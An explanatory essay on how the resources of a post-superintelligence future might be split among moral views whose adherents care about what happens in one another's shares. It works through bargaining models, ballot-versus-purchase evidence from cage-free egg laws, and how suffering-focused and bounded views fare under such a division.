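# Dividing the future among moral views that care about each other's shares

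## Why divide the future among moral views?

Dividing the future among moral views is a proposal for how humanity might use the resources of space over the very long term. Because people disagree about what makes a future good, they would split those resources among their rival moral views, and the adherents of each view would use their share as they thought best. Most people who discuss the idea work on what could follow the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) points out in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that Robert Nozick described an earlier, similar idea, which he called a "meta-utopia", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In a meta-utopia, many communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. Scott Alexander's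 "Archipelago" is another earlier, similar concept.

Here, a *view* is a moral outlook or value system that ranks possible futures and whose adherents take part in the division. A *share* is the part of the future's resources that one view controls. A *division* is a settlement that gives each view a share to use as it judges best. Saying that a view wants or gets something means that its adherents do.

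### What there is to divide

The resources in question are matter and energy, nearly all of them very far away. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *No Easy Eutopia* that the affectable universe, the region that human action could still influence, contains 20 billion galaxies. Reaching them would require fast spacecraft that can travel between galaxies, build copies of themselves from the material they find and carry out general instructions. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival and travel speed* (2021) models civilisations that expand in this way and describes the reward as control of perhaps thousands of superclusters of galaxies.

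Nobody can settle a distant galaxy yet, but the decision about who gets it could come soon and then last. If AI drives an explosive industrial expansion, Moorhouse and MacAskill write, people could begin to settle other star systems within years or decades, and the first wave of settlement would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. Under a first-come rule, a tiny number of claimants might end up with most of them. An early lead could also compound. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of gaining a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists preventing a premature allocation of extraterrestrial resources among the things people could do now. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post on the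 forum LessWrong, objects to the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the distribution of wealth before advanced AI carries over into permanent property rights over cosmic resources and some people buy up other people's galaxies.

If everyone came to share one moral outlook, there would be no need to divide the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives several reasons to doubt this will happen. People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may not last once resources are abundant. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in pleasure and someone who thinks it consists in satisfied preferences both want better hospitals, but if they had the technology to design lives from scratch, the lives they designed would look less and less alike.

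Reflection may not close the gap either. People who start with similar moral views may end up far apart after long reflection, like two people who leave the same spot in different directions and walk a hundred miles. Even two classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently, before they wanted the same future. According to the essay, agreement is more likely if there are objective moral truths to find, though people might learn those truths and decline to act on them. The essay concludes that partial agreement combined with trade or compromise is the most likely route to a very good future, and only under the right conditions. Considerations of this kind raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

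### Near-best and mostly-great futures

Judging whether a division serves a view well requires a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign a value of 0 to human extinction with no morally valuable successor, and a value of 1 to a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *near-best future* has a value of at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great future* has a value of at least 0.5.

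The numbers in between come from comparisons with gambles. A view values a future at 0.5 if it ranks that future equal to a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. This makes the scale more demanding than it looks. If a view values some pleasant, free and prosperous future at 0.4, it implies that a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than the certainty of that pleasant future, which many people would find shocking.

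Because each view has its own scale, the same future can be near-best on one view and almost worthless on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill score this future at 0.8 on a view on which value has a ceiling and at 0.0001 on a view on which it has none.

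### Linear and bounded value

Those two scores differ because the two views value additional resources differently. *Linear value* grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, so twice as many galaxies, put to the best use, are twice as good. Total utilitarianism, which values a future by the sum of all the wellbeing in it, is the standard example. At large scales, linear views are also *separable*, meaning that the value of each parcel of resources doesn't depend on what the other parcels contain. On such a view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would reach one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. *Bounded value* cannot rise above some limit, however many resources go into it. If the limit is low enough, a single galaxy, or a single solar system, may be enough to get close to it.

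A view that puts a limit on value is easy to satisfy only if the limit is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish this kind of limit from one on the value of the whole universe. The universe is so large, and probably contains so many other civilisations, that everything humans could do would move its total value along only a tiny stretch of the curve. A curve is nearly straight over a tiny stretch, so a view that limits the universe's total value behaves in practice like a linear one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that views with a low limit on humanity's contribution face serious theoretical problems. But when dividing the future, whether such a view is correct matters less than whether many people hold it, and many do seem content with a future on a human scale.

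*Convergence and Compromise* takes as its central example a society where most people hold common-sense views, on which a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians use all the other accessible galaxies for a total-utilitarian one. If the galaxies are of roughly equal worth, the utilitarians give up only one part in 20 billion of what they could have had. The majority gives up galaxies it had little use for. Each side gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

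If the common-sense majority kept every galaxy but settled only its own, the utilitarians would lose almost all value. If the utilitarians took every galaxy, they would gain very little from having the Milky Way too, and the majority would lose its home. An even split of the 20 billion galaxies would satisfy the majority but leave the utilitarians at 50%, right at the threshold of a mostly-great future. Giving the majority the Milky Way and the utilitarians the rest does far better than an even split because it follows what each side wants.

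Two linear views that want the same galaxies cannot make such an arrangement. One view's share is whatever the other doesn't hold, so their scores add up to 100%. With three such views, at least one must fall short of the mostly-great line. A use of resources that scores highly on two views at once would be an exception, but linear views tend to be exacting about the single best use of each parcel, and the best uses on two views rarely coincide. Similar views can even have less to gain from a settlement than dissimilar ones. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both prize worship but of different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a settlement with Claudia than from one with Bob.

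It is uncertain how often the favourable case will arise. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* predicts that extremely rich people will spend mostly on any linear preferences they have, because they will quickly satisfy their others. One galaxy would then satisfy fewer people. But groups could still differ in other ways, even when very rich. Some may want rocky planets in habitable zones, and others beautiful regions of space. Some may value the solar system more than distant galaxies, want resources sooner, or be more willing to bet on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Any of these differences lets a division do better than a split by number, even between views that never reach a ceiling.

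### A two-party calculation

The essay *Stratified Utopia* (2025) develops this into a proposal with a small model. It contrasts *mundane* values, which saturate at human-scale quantities, favour the near future and attach to physical things and places, with *exotic* values, which grow linearly with resources and weight all times equally. Mundane values depend on *proximal* resources, near Earth in space and time, while exotic values can be satisfied with *distal* ones, in remote galaxies and the far future. A stratified utopia therefore allocates the cosmos in shells around the Earth. The innermost shell is a world much like the present one, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Shells further out have longer lives, material abundance and virtual worlds. The outermost might hold minds in states of optimised welfare, or mindless matter arranged to maximise some ideal.

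The essay favors dividing the future by space rather than by time. If mundane values held everything for the first million years and exotic values took over afterwards, the descendants of people from the first period would then have to hand over Earth and their own bodies for conversion.

In the model, *x* is the proportion of proximal resources that goes to the exotic side and *y* the proportion of distal resources that goes to it. The mundane side gets the rest. Their utilities are:

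- U(mundane) = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
- U(exotic) = x + 100y

Each side thus cares a hundred times as much about one kind of resource as about the other. An even split sets x and y at one half and gives each side 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the sides specialise, with x = 0 and y = 1, the mundane side gets all the proximal resources and the exotic side gets all the distal ones. Each side then has a utility of 100, which is 49.5 more than under the even split. The reverse assignment, x = 1 and y = 0, gives each side only 1. A side that took the whole cosmos would get 101, so specialisation gives both sides about 99% of their maximum, which is comfortably near-best.

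Two standard bargaining solutions select specialisation when the fallback without a deal is the even split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

The size of the gain depends on the figure of 100. If it is replaced with *r*, specialisation gives each side *r* out of a possible *r* + 1. That is exactly 90%, the threshold of a near-best future, when *r* = 9, and 67% when *r* = 2. When *r* = 1, both sides value both kinds of resource equally, and each gets 50%, no better than the even split. Both utilities are linear, so the whole gain comes from the two sides wanting different things, not from saturation.

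The essay puts the chance of something like a stratified utopia at about 5%, the product of rough guesses for four premises: that resources go to the values that give them the most weight (75%), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens (50%), that they still favor different resources at that point (45%), and that the allocation lasts (30%). The moral case also depends heavily on the third premise. If people with mundane values came to want distant galaxies after long reflection, the division would satisfy an outlook they had outgrown.

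The formulas also assume that the mundane side's utility depends only on the resources it holds, 1 − x and 1 − y. Its utility is still 100 whether the exotic side fills its galaxies with joyful minds, mindless matter or minds in agony. The Milky Way example similarly assumes that the common-sense majority is satisfied whatever happens in the other galaxies, and that the utilitarians are satisfied whatever happens in this one.

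Many real moral views give weight to what happens in shares other than their own, and any such weight is an *outside concern*. Some people object to suffering wherever it occurs, some condemn certain practices whoever engages in them, and some judge a world by its average or its inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives (the latter put preventing suffering ahead of creating good things) from which settling other star systems might be a catastrophe under any system of allocation. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* argued in a comment that some people's utopias are worse than nothing to one another. The author replied that people who see nature as a pit of suffering usually care about scale and would therefore care far more about distant resources. But this only moves the conflict outwards, since someone who cares about suffering at scale will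 care about it in the distant shares too. For a view that objects to any suffering at all on Earth, the author conceded, "I don't have a good answer for handling such cases."

The calculation therefore leaves open how much of the gain from dividing the future remains if each side's utility also depends on what the others do with their shares, and whether any arrangement can recover what is lost.

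## In what ways can a view care about shares that are not its own?

A more general formula than the two-party model's lets a view care about everything that happens. Suppose *n* views divide the future, and let x_j stand for what happens in share *j*, including how large that share is. Write V_i(x_1, …, x_n) for the value that view *i* places on the whole. It can take three forms:

- V_i = u_i(x_i). Only the view's own share matters. Forethought imagines people who want to own more and more galaxies for their own sake, like collector's items. Such people have no reason to mind what others do with theirs.
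- V_i = u_i(x_i) + Σ e_ij(x_j), where the sum runs over all the other shares. The term e_ij(x_j) is what view *i* gains or loses from what happens in share *j*. This is an *additive outside concern*: it raises or lowers the view's total without changing what its own share is worth.
- No sum of this kind gives V_i, because the worth of x_i itself depends on what the other shares contain. This is *interdependent value*.

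With an additive concern, how much better one use of share *i* is than another doesn't depend on what the other views do, whereas with interdependent value it can. Suppose a view wants at least one galaxy of wild nature to exist and doesn't care where. Keeping one of its own galaxies wild is worth a great deal to it if no other view does so, and nothing if another view already has.

This test needs a scale that measures how much better one future is than another, such as one based on which gambles the view accepts. If V_i is the product of the contents of two shares, taking its logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing the order of the futures. But it also changes which gambles V_i favors, so a view that accepts the gambles favored by the original V_i has interdependent value.

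An additive concern for other shares doesn't affect how a view uses its own. The outside terms don't depend on x_i, so any use of the share that maximises u_i also maximises V_i. Without bargaining, a view that strongly objects to how others use their shares will run its own galaxies exactly as it would if it didn't know about the others. The strength of its objections therefore can't be inferred from those galaxies alone.

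### Separable views can care about every share

It is tempting to assume that the adherents of a separable view will be satisfied once they have their share. Total utilitarianism is a counterexample. Its value function is

V = W(x_1) + W(x_2) + … + W(x_n)

where W(x_j) is the sum of all the wellbeing in share *j*. Anyone can work out each term without knowing the others, so the view is separable. But every share has a term, and a unit of wellbeing counts the same in all of them. When the common-sense majority turns the Milky Way into a utopia, the utilitarians count the happiness of the people there as a gain, although the galaxy isn't theirs. If the majority filled it with misery instead, they would count a loss.

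A total utilitarian cares about having their own share only because they get to decide what happens there. So separability rules out views on which the value of what happens in one share depends on what happens in another, but it allows a view to care any amount about other shares, as long as the value of each share is simply added to the total.

### What views object to and what they welcome

The simplest additive case is concern about suffering in other shares. Forethought imagines Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Each animal that Alice mistreats is a loss to Bob, and the loss is the same whatever happens in his own share.

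Other people condemn an act wherever anyone does it, and may do so even if nobody gets hurt. In the nineteenth century, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy. The US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop, and in 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation that it should prohibit the practice. Forethought cites this to show how pressure to conform can change what people believe. It is also an example of a majority interfering in a minority's households.

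An objection of this kind is additive if a view loses something each time somebody performs the act. Other objections are only about whether the act happens at all, which makes the view's value interdependent. The view that objects to any suffering on Earth is an example, with a score of −1 if there is any and 0 otherwise. Once one share contains the forbidden thing, adding it to a second share makes the outcome no worse for such a view, and keeping it out of one's own share achieves nothing.

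Two views can also claim the same place. The stratified-utopia proposal gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it. Its author thinks contested sacred sites are more common than absolute objections to suffering on Earth, and concedes that they prevent a future in which nobody has anything to mourn. Giving the site to one side does not settle the dispute, because the other side's loss comes from what happens there. Extra galaxies don't help either, because both sides care about this particular site.

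Annie and Bob, who worship different gods, have an easier problem. They compete for resources, but each can worship in their own share, and neither loses anything from the other's worship unless they think it is wrong.

Some people care about their rank. Forethought mentions someone who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival has. This concern could be additive or interdependent, depending on what exactly the person wants. Let *a* be the number of installations the person has and *b* the number the rival has. If the value is *a* − *b*, the concern is additive, since each new installation is worth 1 whatever the rival builds. If the value is 1 when *a* is greater than *b* and 0 otherwise, the concern is interdependent, since a tenth installation is worth 1 if the rival has nine and 0 if the rival has twenty. Two rivals who each want to have more than the other can't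 both succeed, and if they tie, neither does. Views that judge a future by its average wellbeing or its inequality are interdependent as well.

Outside concerns can also be positive. Someone might pay to free a caged bird only because they want it to be free. Forethought considers a future in which most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, minds that run on computers, and a minority cares a lot. That minority gains whenever digital beings are treated well in any share. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it.

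### Four views and a hundred galaxies

A small example combines several of these concerns. Four views each get 25 of 100 galaxies. A hedonist view fills its galaxies with blissful copied minds, and a nature-loving view fills its galaxies with wild nature. A traditionalist view spreads its own way of life and dislikes the hedonist's copied minds, though less than it likes its own way of life. A suffering-minimising view objects to wild nature because animals suffer in it. It cares about nothing else, so it leaves its own galaxies empty.

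| View | What it counts | From its own share | From other shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | +1 per galaxy of blissful copied minds | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Nature-lover | +1 per galaxy of wild nature | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Suffering-minimiser | −1 per galaxy of wild nature | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Traditionalist | +1 per galaxy of its own way of life, −0.4 per galaxy of copied minds | 25 | −10 | 15 |

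Each total is in that view's own units, with an empty galaxy valued at 0, so the sum of the four totals would be meaningless. All the outside concerns are additive, and each view uses its share just as it would if it ignored the others.

The best score the suffering-minimiser could get is 0, which it would reach by controlling all 100 galaxies and leaving them empty. It values its own 25 galaxies only because the nature-lover doesn't control them. Receiving ten of the hedonist's galaxies would leave its score at −25, while receiving ten of the nature-lover's would raise it to −15.

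### Evidence from buying and voting

Whether people have these concerns is a separate question from whether a division should give them any weight. The best-studied evidence that people have them is about eggs. A shopper's basket is a little like a share because the shopper alone decides what goes into it, while a ban on a product affects everyone's basket. In 2008, about 64% of California's voters backed Proposition 2, which outlawed the cages that produced the eggs most of them bought. Economists call the difference between support for such a rule and the proportion of purchases that already comply with it the *vote-buy gap*.

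Some people vote to ban products that they themselves buy. The gap between votes and purchases could also arise because the voters and the shoppers are different people, since vegans can vote against cages but don't buy eggs. To check, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, had the same people make both decisions, with real food and real money. Participants first chose between a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the conventional cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from what was left. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had chosen the conventional cookie voted to ban it.

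It is harder to say why. One idea is that shoppers don't realise they are buying caged eggs. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Jayson Lusk, a co-author of the experiment, reports some support for this, but he says that even when participants had clear information, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases. An earlier thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, reported no strong support for any explanation.

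If voters cared about the hens affected by other people's purchases, the gap should also have been larger in larger groups, where a ban changes more purchases, but it was larger in smaller groups. Lusk's remaining explanation is that people may have one set of preferences when they shop and another, more public-spirited set when they vote. The ban did have a drawback, since between 21.74% and 43.38% of the people who had bought a cookie before the ban, depending on the treatment, bought none afterwards.

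Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, argue that one consistent set of preferences is enough to produce the gap. In their model, a shopper loses an amount λ for every buyer of caged eggs, and some shoppers have a larger λ than others. Let *N* be the number of other people who buy caged eggs, *u* the value of having eggs, p1 the price of caged eggs and p2 the higher price of cage-free ones. The shopper's payoffs are:

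- buying caged eggs: u − λ(N + 1) − p1
- buying cage-free eggs: u − λN − p2
- buying none: −λN

The term λN is an additive outside concern. It appears in all three lines, so it cancels when the shopper compares them, just as outside terms drop out when a view decides how to use its own share. The shopper will buy cage-free eggs only if λ is greater than the price difference, p2 − p1. But a ban removes the entire loss of λ(N + 1), so a buyer of caged eggs will vote for it if λ is greater than (p2 − p1)/(N + 1).

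The average price difference in California was $1.37 a dozen. With 999 other buyers, someone needs a λ above $1.37 to buy cage-free eggs, but only a little over a tenth of a cent to vote for the ban.

Vukina and colleagues compared the model with the 2018 vote on California's Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Across 18,837 precincts, 62% of voters on average supported it, while cage-free eggs made up 15% of the eggs sold, a gap of 47 points. As the model predicts, the gap was larger where the price difference was larger. It was smaller where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a proxy for not caring about hens. The model also predicts that the gap grows with the number of buyers. That can't be tested with one statewide vote, and in the snack experiment the gap was smaller in larger groups.

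The measure also applies to farms in other states that sell eggs in California. But it does not cover the eggs that people in other states eat, so it is weaker evidence about concern for what separate societies do among themselves.

Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, estimated how much this concern is worth to people in money. Woolley first used shop data to estimate how much extra Californians would pay for cage-free eggs for their own consumption. The median was 11 cents a dozen, far less than the typical extra cost of $1.06. Woolley then used votes in 19,061 precincts to estimate how much support for the ban fell as its expected cost rose. Any value implied by the votes beyond that implied by purchases must come from the collective outcome. For the median voter, that was about $17 of a total of $20 a year.

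The method doesn't assume that the concern is additive, because it allows people's enjoyment of their own eggs to depend on how hens in general live. However, the $17 is a remainder, so it could also include the satisfaction of voting for hens. Woolley puts the proportion of buyers who chose cage-free eggs at 25%, which would make the gap about 38 points instead of 47.

Similar gaps exist outside the egg market. Vukina and colleagues cite a 1976 referendum in Michigan, where voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers by 64% to 36%, although returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases. But they also cite a Swedish study that found no difference between people's wish to avoid genetically modified food and their willingness to ban it.

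Surveys, where answers have no consequences for respondents, give smaller but still substantial numbers. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people about various causes, and close to 20% would vote for laws to address an issue but not donate to it. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* summarises a survey of 3,000 egg consumers in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, where eggs must be cage-free. Asked how much cheaper eggs would have to be before they would vote to lift the requirement, 32.5% said no saving would be enough.

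People also support good outcomes that they won't pay for alone. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes an online experiment in which 1,600 people played the "rich" members of groups of 4 or 200, each half rich and half poor. Rich players started with 350 cents and poor ones with 10. The rich were more willing to vote for a transfer from all the rich to all the poor than to give money individually, whether the gift was split among all the poor or went to one chosen at random. Support for the transfer was the same in small and large groups, but individual giving fell as groups grew, so this time the gap between the two widened with group size.

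Wording also affected giving. When the experimenters called the recipient of an individual gift a "matched partner" instead of a randomly selected person, the rich gave about as readily as they voted, even in groups of 200.

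## How much can a view lose to what others do?

In the hundred-galaxy example, the suffering-minimiser ended on −25 although nobody interfered with its share. Suffering-minimisers care a great deal about what others do and have no use for galaxies of their own, so they are a hard case for any plan to divide the future. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) uses the title term for all ethical views that give special priority to reducing suffering, and credits the writer Brian Tomasik with coining it. These views differ in how much they count happiness, so they also differ in how much they value a share.

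### Four suffering-focused views

Let H be the total happiness in a future and S the total suffering, both counted over every share.

- On the *absolute* form, only suffering counts, so V = −S.
- On the *lexical* form, the future with less suffering is always better, and happiness only breaks ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.
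- On the *threshold* form, enough happiness can outweigh some suffering, but there is an amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh. *Negative utilitarianism*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, places this between the lexical and weighted forms.
- On the *weighted* form, V = H − kS, where k is greater than 1. Suffering counts for more than happiness, but enough happiness can always make up for it.

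Contestabile (2016) lists all four in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, a review of an essay in which the philosopher Toby Ord argues against them. Contestabile calls the weighted form "weak".

Suppose the adherents of each form receive 25 galaxies. On the absolute form, happy lives add nothing to V and any life with some suffering subtracts from it, so the best use of the galaxies is to leave them empty. That scores 0, the same as owning none. If a galaxy already contained suffering animals, the adherents would have reason to end that suffering, but everything else that matters to them happens in other shares. Their galaxies are otherwise useful only indirectly, because nobody else can fill them with suffering and the adherents could offer them to others who agree to avoid suffering in their own shares.

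Adherents of the lexical form can fill their 25 galaxies with happy lives, provided those lives contain no suffering, but they would give up all 25 to prevent a single headache in somebody else's share. Adherents of the threshold form could build a society where people have headaches, and would sacrifice it only to prevent suffering beyond the threshold. Adherents of the weighted form would build much as a total utilitarian does, but would accept less suffering.

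### Why people hold these views

The absolute form depends on the claim that happiness has no value of its own. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* describes one argument for this claim, that suffering is a problem that needs solving, while the absence of pleasure is not a problem for anyone as long as nobody who exists goes without it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) illustrates the idea with a thousand Buddhist monks who are meditating in perfect contentment. Their temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them. You can't prevent this, but you can release a gas that will make them euphoric, with no side effects. Releasing it seems kind but hardly urgent, whereas nobody would say it matters little whether a thousand people in mild pain end up in agony. Critics may object that if the monks had started out euphoric,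 taking the euphoria away would look like a loss. The Center, a research organisation that gives priority to preventing suffering, accepts that this framing changes some people's reactions, but says the contented monks would still be perfectly fine. The example also concerns people who already exist, so it leaves open whether a world of contented monks is better than an empty one.

In another of the Center's cases, you can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to a planet where a thousand beings are miserable and give them the means to live happily. Many people would help the thousand, but the weighted form can explain this only with an enormous weight. If happy and miserable lives are equally far from neutral, helping the thousand is worth 1,000 × (1 + k) and creating the million is worth 1,000,000, so k has to exceed 999. Those who would help the thousand may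 instead accept the philosopher Jan Narveson's idea, quoted by Vinding, that morality favours making people happy and is neutral about creating happy people.

The threshold form rests mostly on cases of torture. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, imagines a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones. He wouldn't press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he has no survey to show it. In evolved animals the worst pains exceed the best pleasures, because a single event can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single event can improve them as much. Designed minds might have pleasures as intense as any pain. He claims that preventing extreme suffering would still come first, because no promise of later bliss compensates somebody in the moment of torture.

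*Against Negative Utilitarianism* raises a standard objection to the threshold form. If the water scalding someone is cooled a little at a time until it is only slightly uncomfortable, the threshold form implies that at some point two almost identical pains differ so much that no quantity of the milder one could be as bad as the other. Tomasik answers by putting the threshold where the sufferer would stop agreeing to go on for the sake of a later reward. Several of his readers replied that someone in ecstasy might likewise accept any amount of later suffering to make it continue, and the rule would then imply that no amount of suffering could outweigh the ecstasy.

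One reason to care about suffering in another view's galaxy comes from an argument by Vinding. Few people would accept a hundred dollars in return for someone being tortured for an hour. Vinding asks how it can then be acceptable to keep a hundred dollars that would prevent the same torture, when the outcomes are practically identical. He also argues that the victim's identity and distance should not matter. Someone who accepts this has no reason to care less about suffering in a galaxy because it belongs to others. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and for them suffering they had no part in may count for less, though it may still count for something.

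Vinding then points to the size of the future. Suppose 99.999999% of a population of 10^32 people were extremely happy. If the remaining one in a hundred million had lives full of extreme suffering, that would still be 10^24 people.

### Loss compared with what?

Up to now, the value of a future has been a fraction of the best that a view could hope for. In general terms, that fraction is

(V − Z) / (B − Z)

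where V is the value of the outcome, B the value of the best feasible future and Z the value of whatever counts as zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill set Z at human extinction. This works for a total utilitarian. On the absolute suffering-focused view, though, no future is better than one without suffering, and an empty universe is such a future. B and Z are therefore equal, and the fraction has a zero in the denominator.

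It is still possible to say how much better or worse off the view is than in some other situation, which economists call a *baseline*. The suffering-minimiser's −25 looks very different depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | Score there | Effect of the division |
|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy is empty | 0 | −25 |
| No agreement, and each of the four views has a one-in-four chance of taking everything | −25 on average | 0 |
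| The nature-lover rules all 100 galaxies | −100 | +75 |
| The hedonist rules all 100 galaxies | 0 | −25 |

The second row also holds for other views. If a view's value adds up galaxy by galaxy, a guaranteed quarter of the galaxies has the same expected value as a one-in-four chance of all of them. This is true of the view's own share and of every share it objects to. The traditionalist, for example, gets 15 from the division and an average of 15 from the lottery. Such views gain from a division only if the alternative is worse than a fair lottery, perhaps because a war would destroy some of the galaxies, or if the division matches galaxies to tastes better than chance would.

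A different repair is to measure from the worst outcome upwards. If 100 galaxies of wild nature count as 0 and 100 empty galaxies as 1, the suffering-minimiser scores 75% under the division. But wild nature is surely not the worst possible use of a galaxy. If deliberately maximised suffering were a thousand times worse, the bottom of the scale would drop from −100 to −100,000, and the same division would score 99.975% even though nothing in any galaxy had changed.

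Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar complaint about scales that run between extreme outcomes, which some philosophers use to compare the stakes for different moral views. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the region humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who used such a scale and was unsure which view was right would have had to respond by cutting the weight they gave to unbounded views by a factor of a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd.

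The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. The bold one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among three views: one that sets no limits on value, one that limits it in both directions, and one that limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

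- If all three views agree on the distance between extinction and the best feasible future, the cautious option wins easily and the bold one is far worse than extinction.
- If the scale equalises how widely value varies across possible outcomes, the two options come out almost level.
- If the scale comes from comparing the views in pairs and asking what they already agree on, the bold option looks far better.

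The pairwise comparison also shows how the absolute suffering-focused view relates to more familiar ones. Some views put a ceiling on the value of good things but no limit on how bad things can be. As the ceiling approaches zero, such a view comes close to counting only suffering, while its judgements about bad things stay the same. The suffering-minimiser's losses are therefore an extreme case of what can happen to any view with a low ceiling.

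### Adding goods and bads

Division best served views with low ceilings, like that of the majority content with the Milky Way. The Center on Long-Term Risk also offers a suffering-focused argument for such a ceiling. It imagines a civilisation of ten billion perfectly happy people that could become a billion times larger, but only if every life contained some suffering. The Center thinks most people would probably keep the small one, although many would welcome doubling its size with no loss of quality. It takes this as a sign that happiness has diminishing returns, while extra lives of extreme suffering stay just as bad however many there already are.

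How much such a view loses in a division depends on how it combines good and bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods. Under *joint aggregation*, the view subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies its limit to the difference. Under *separate aggregation*, it applies one limit to the goods and another to the bads, if they have one, and then adds the results.

One example compares 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads with 5 units of goods and no bads. Suppose the limiting function is f(x) = x / (1 + |x|), which levels off at 1 for large goods and at −1 for large bads. The joint method applies f to goods minus bads, so the first outcome is worth f(9) = 0.9 and the second f(5) = 0.83, and the first is better. The separate method applies f to goods and bads separately and adds the results, so the first outcome is worth only f(10) + f(−1) = 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41, and the second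 is better. Under the separate method, the 5 extra units of goods add only 0.08, which cannot make up for the 0.5 lost to the bad.

To see how this affects a division, suppose we replace the suffering-minimiser with a view that has 25 galaxies of things it considers good. It values each of these galaxies at +1 and each of the nature-lover's galaxies of wild nature at −1, and it is indifferent to the other two shares. The table shows its score for different amounts of wild nature, first if it has no limit and then if one galaxy of goods is enough for it.

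| How the view counts | 25 galaxies of wild nature | 24 | 1 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Ceiling of 1, joint | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling of 1, separate, no floor | −24 | −23 | 0 | 1 |
| Ceiling of 1, separate, floor of −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The linear view loses 25 out of a possible 100. The view in the third row loses the same 25 galaxies' worth, but the most it could ever gain is 1, so its loss from the nature-lover's share is 25 times its largest possible gain. It gains nothing from a second galaxy of goods, which made it easy to satisfy when it ignored other shares but now leaves it with almost nothing to offset the loss. More territory would help only if it came from the nature-lover.

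The joint view can make up for the bads with more goods. If there are 25 galaxies of nature elsewhere, it needs 26 galaxies of goods to reach its ceiling, instead of one. It therefore competes for galaxies, when before it would have left nearly all of them to others.

Under the lottery, the joint view and the separate view without a floor both have an expected score of −24.75, from a quarter chance of +1 and a quarter chance of −100. Division raises the separate view's score by 0.75, to −24, and the joint view's by 24.75, to 0. The joint view gains more because the goods in one share now exist alongside the bads in another and can cancel them.

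Moorhouse and MacAskill find the joint method hard to believe, which is a problem for division. On this method, a future with a million galaxies of bads and a million galaxies of goods that exactly balance them is no better than extinction, but adding one star with a common-sense utopia around it makes the future mostly great. The table contains a small version of this example, since the joint view goes from 0 to its maximum when a single galaxy of nature disappears.

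They also reject floors, because a separate view already near its floor would accept any amount of further suffering in exchange for a small quantity of new goods. Separate aggregation without a floor is therefore perhaps the least implausible option for a view with a ceiling, but it also loses the most in the table.

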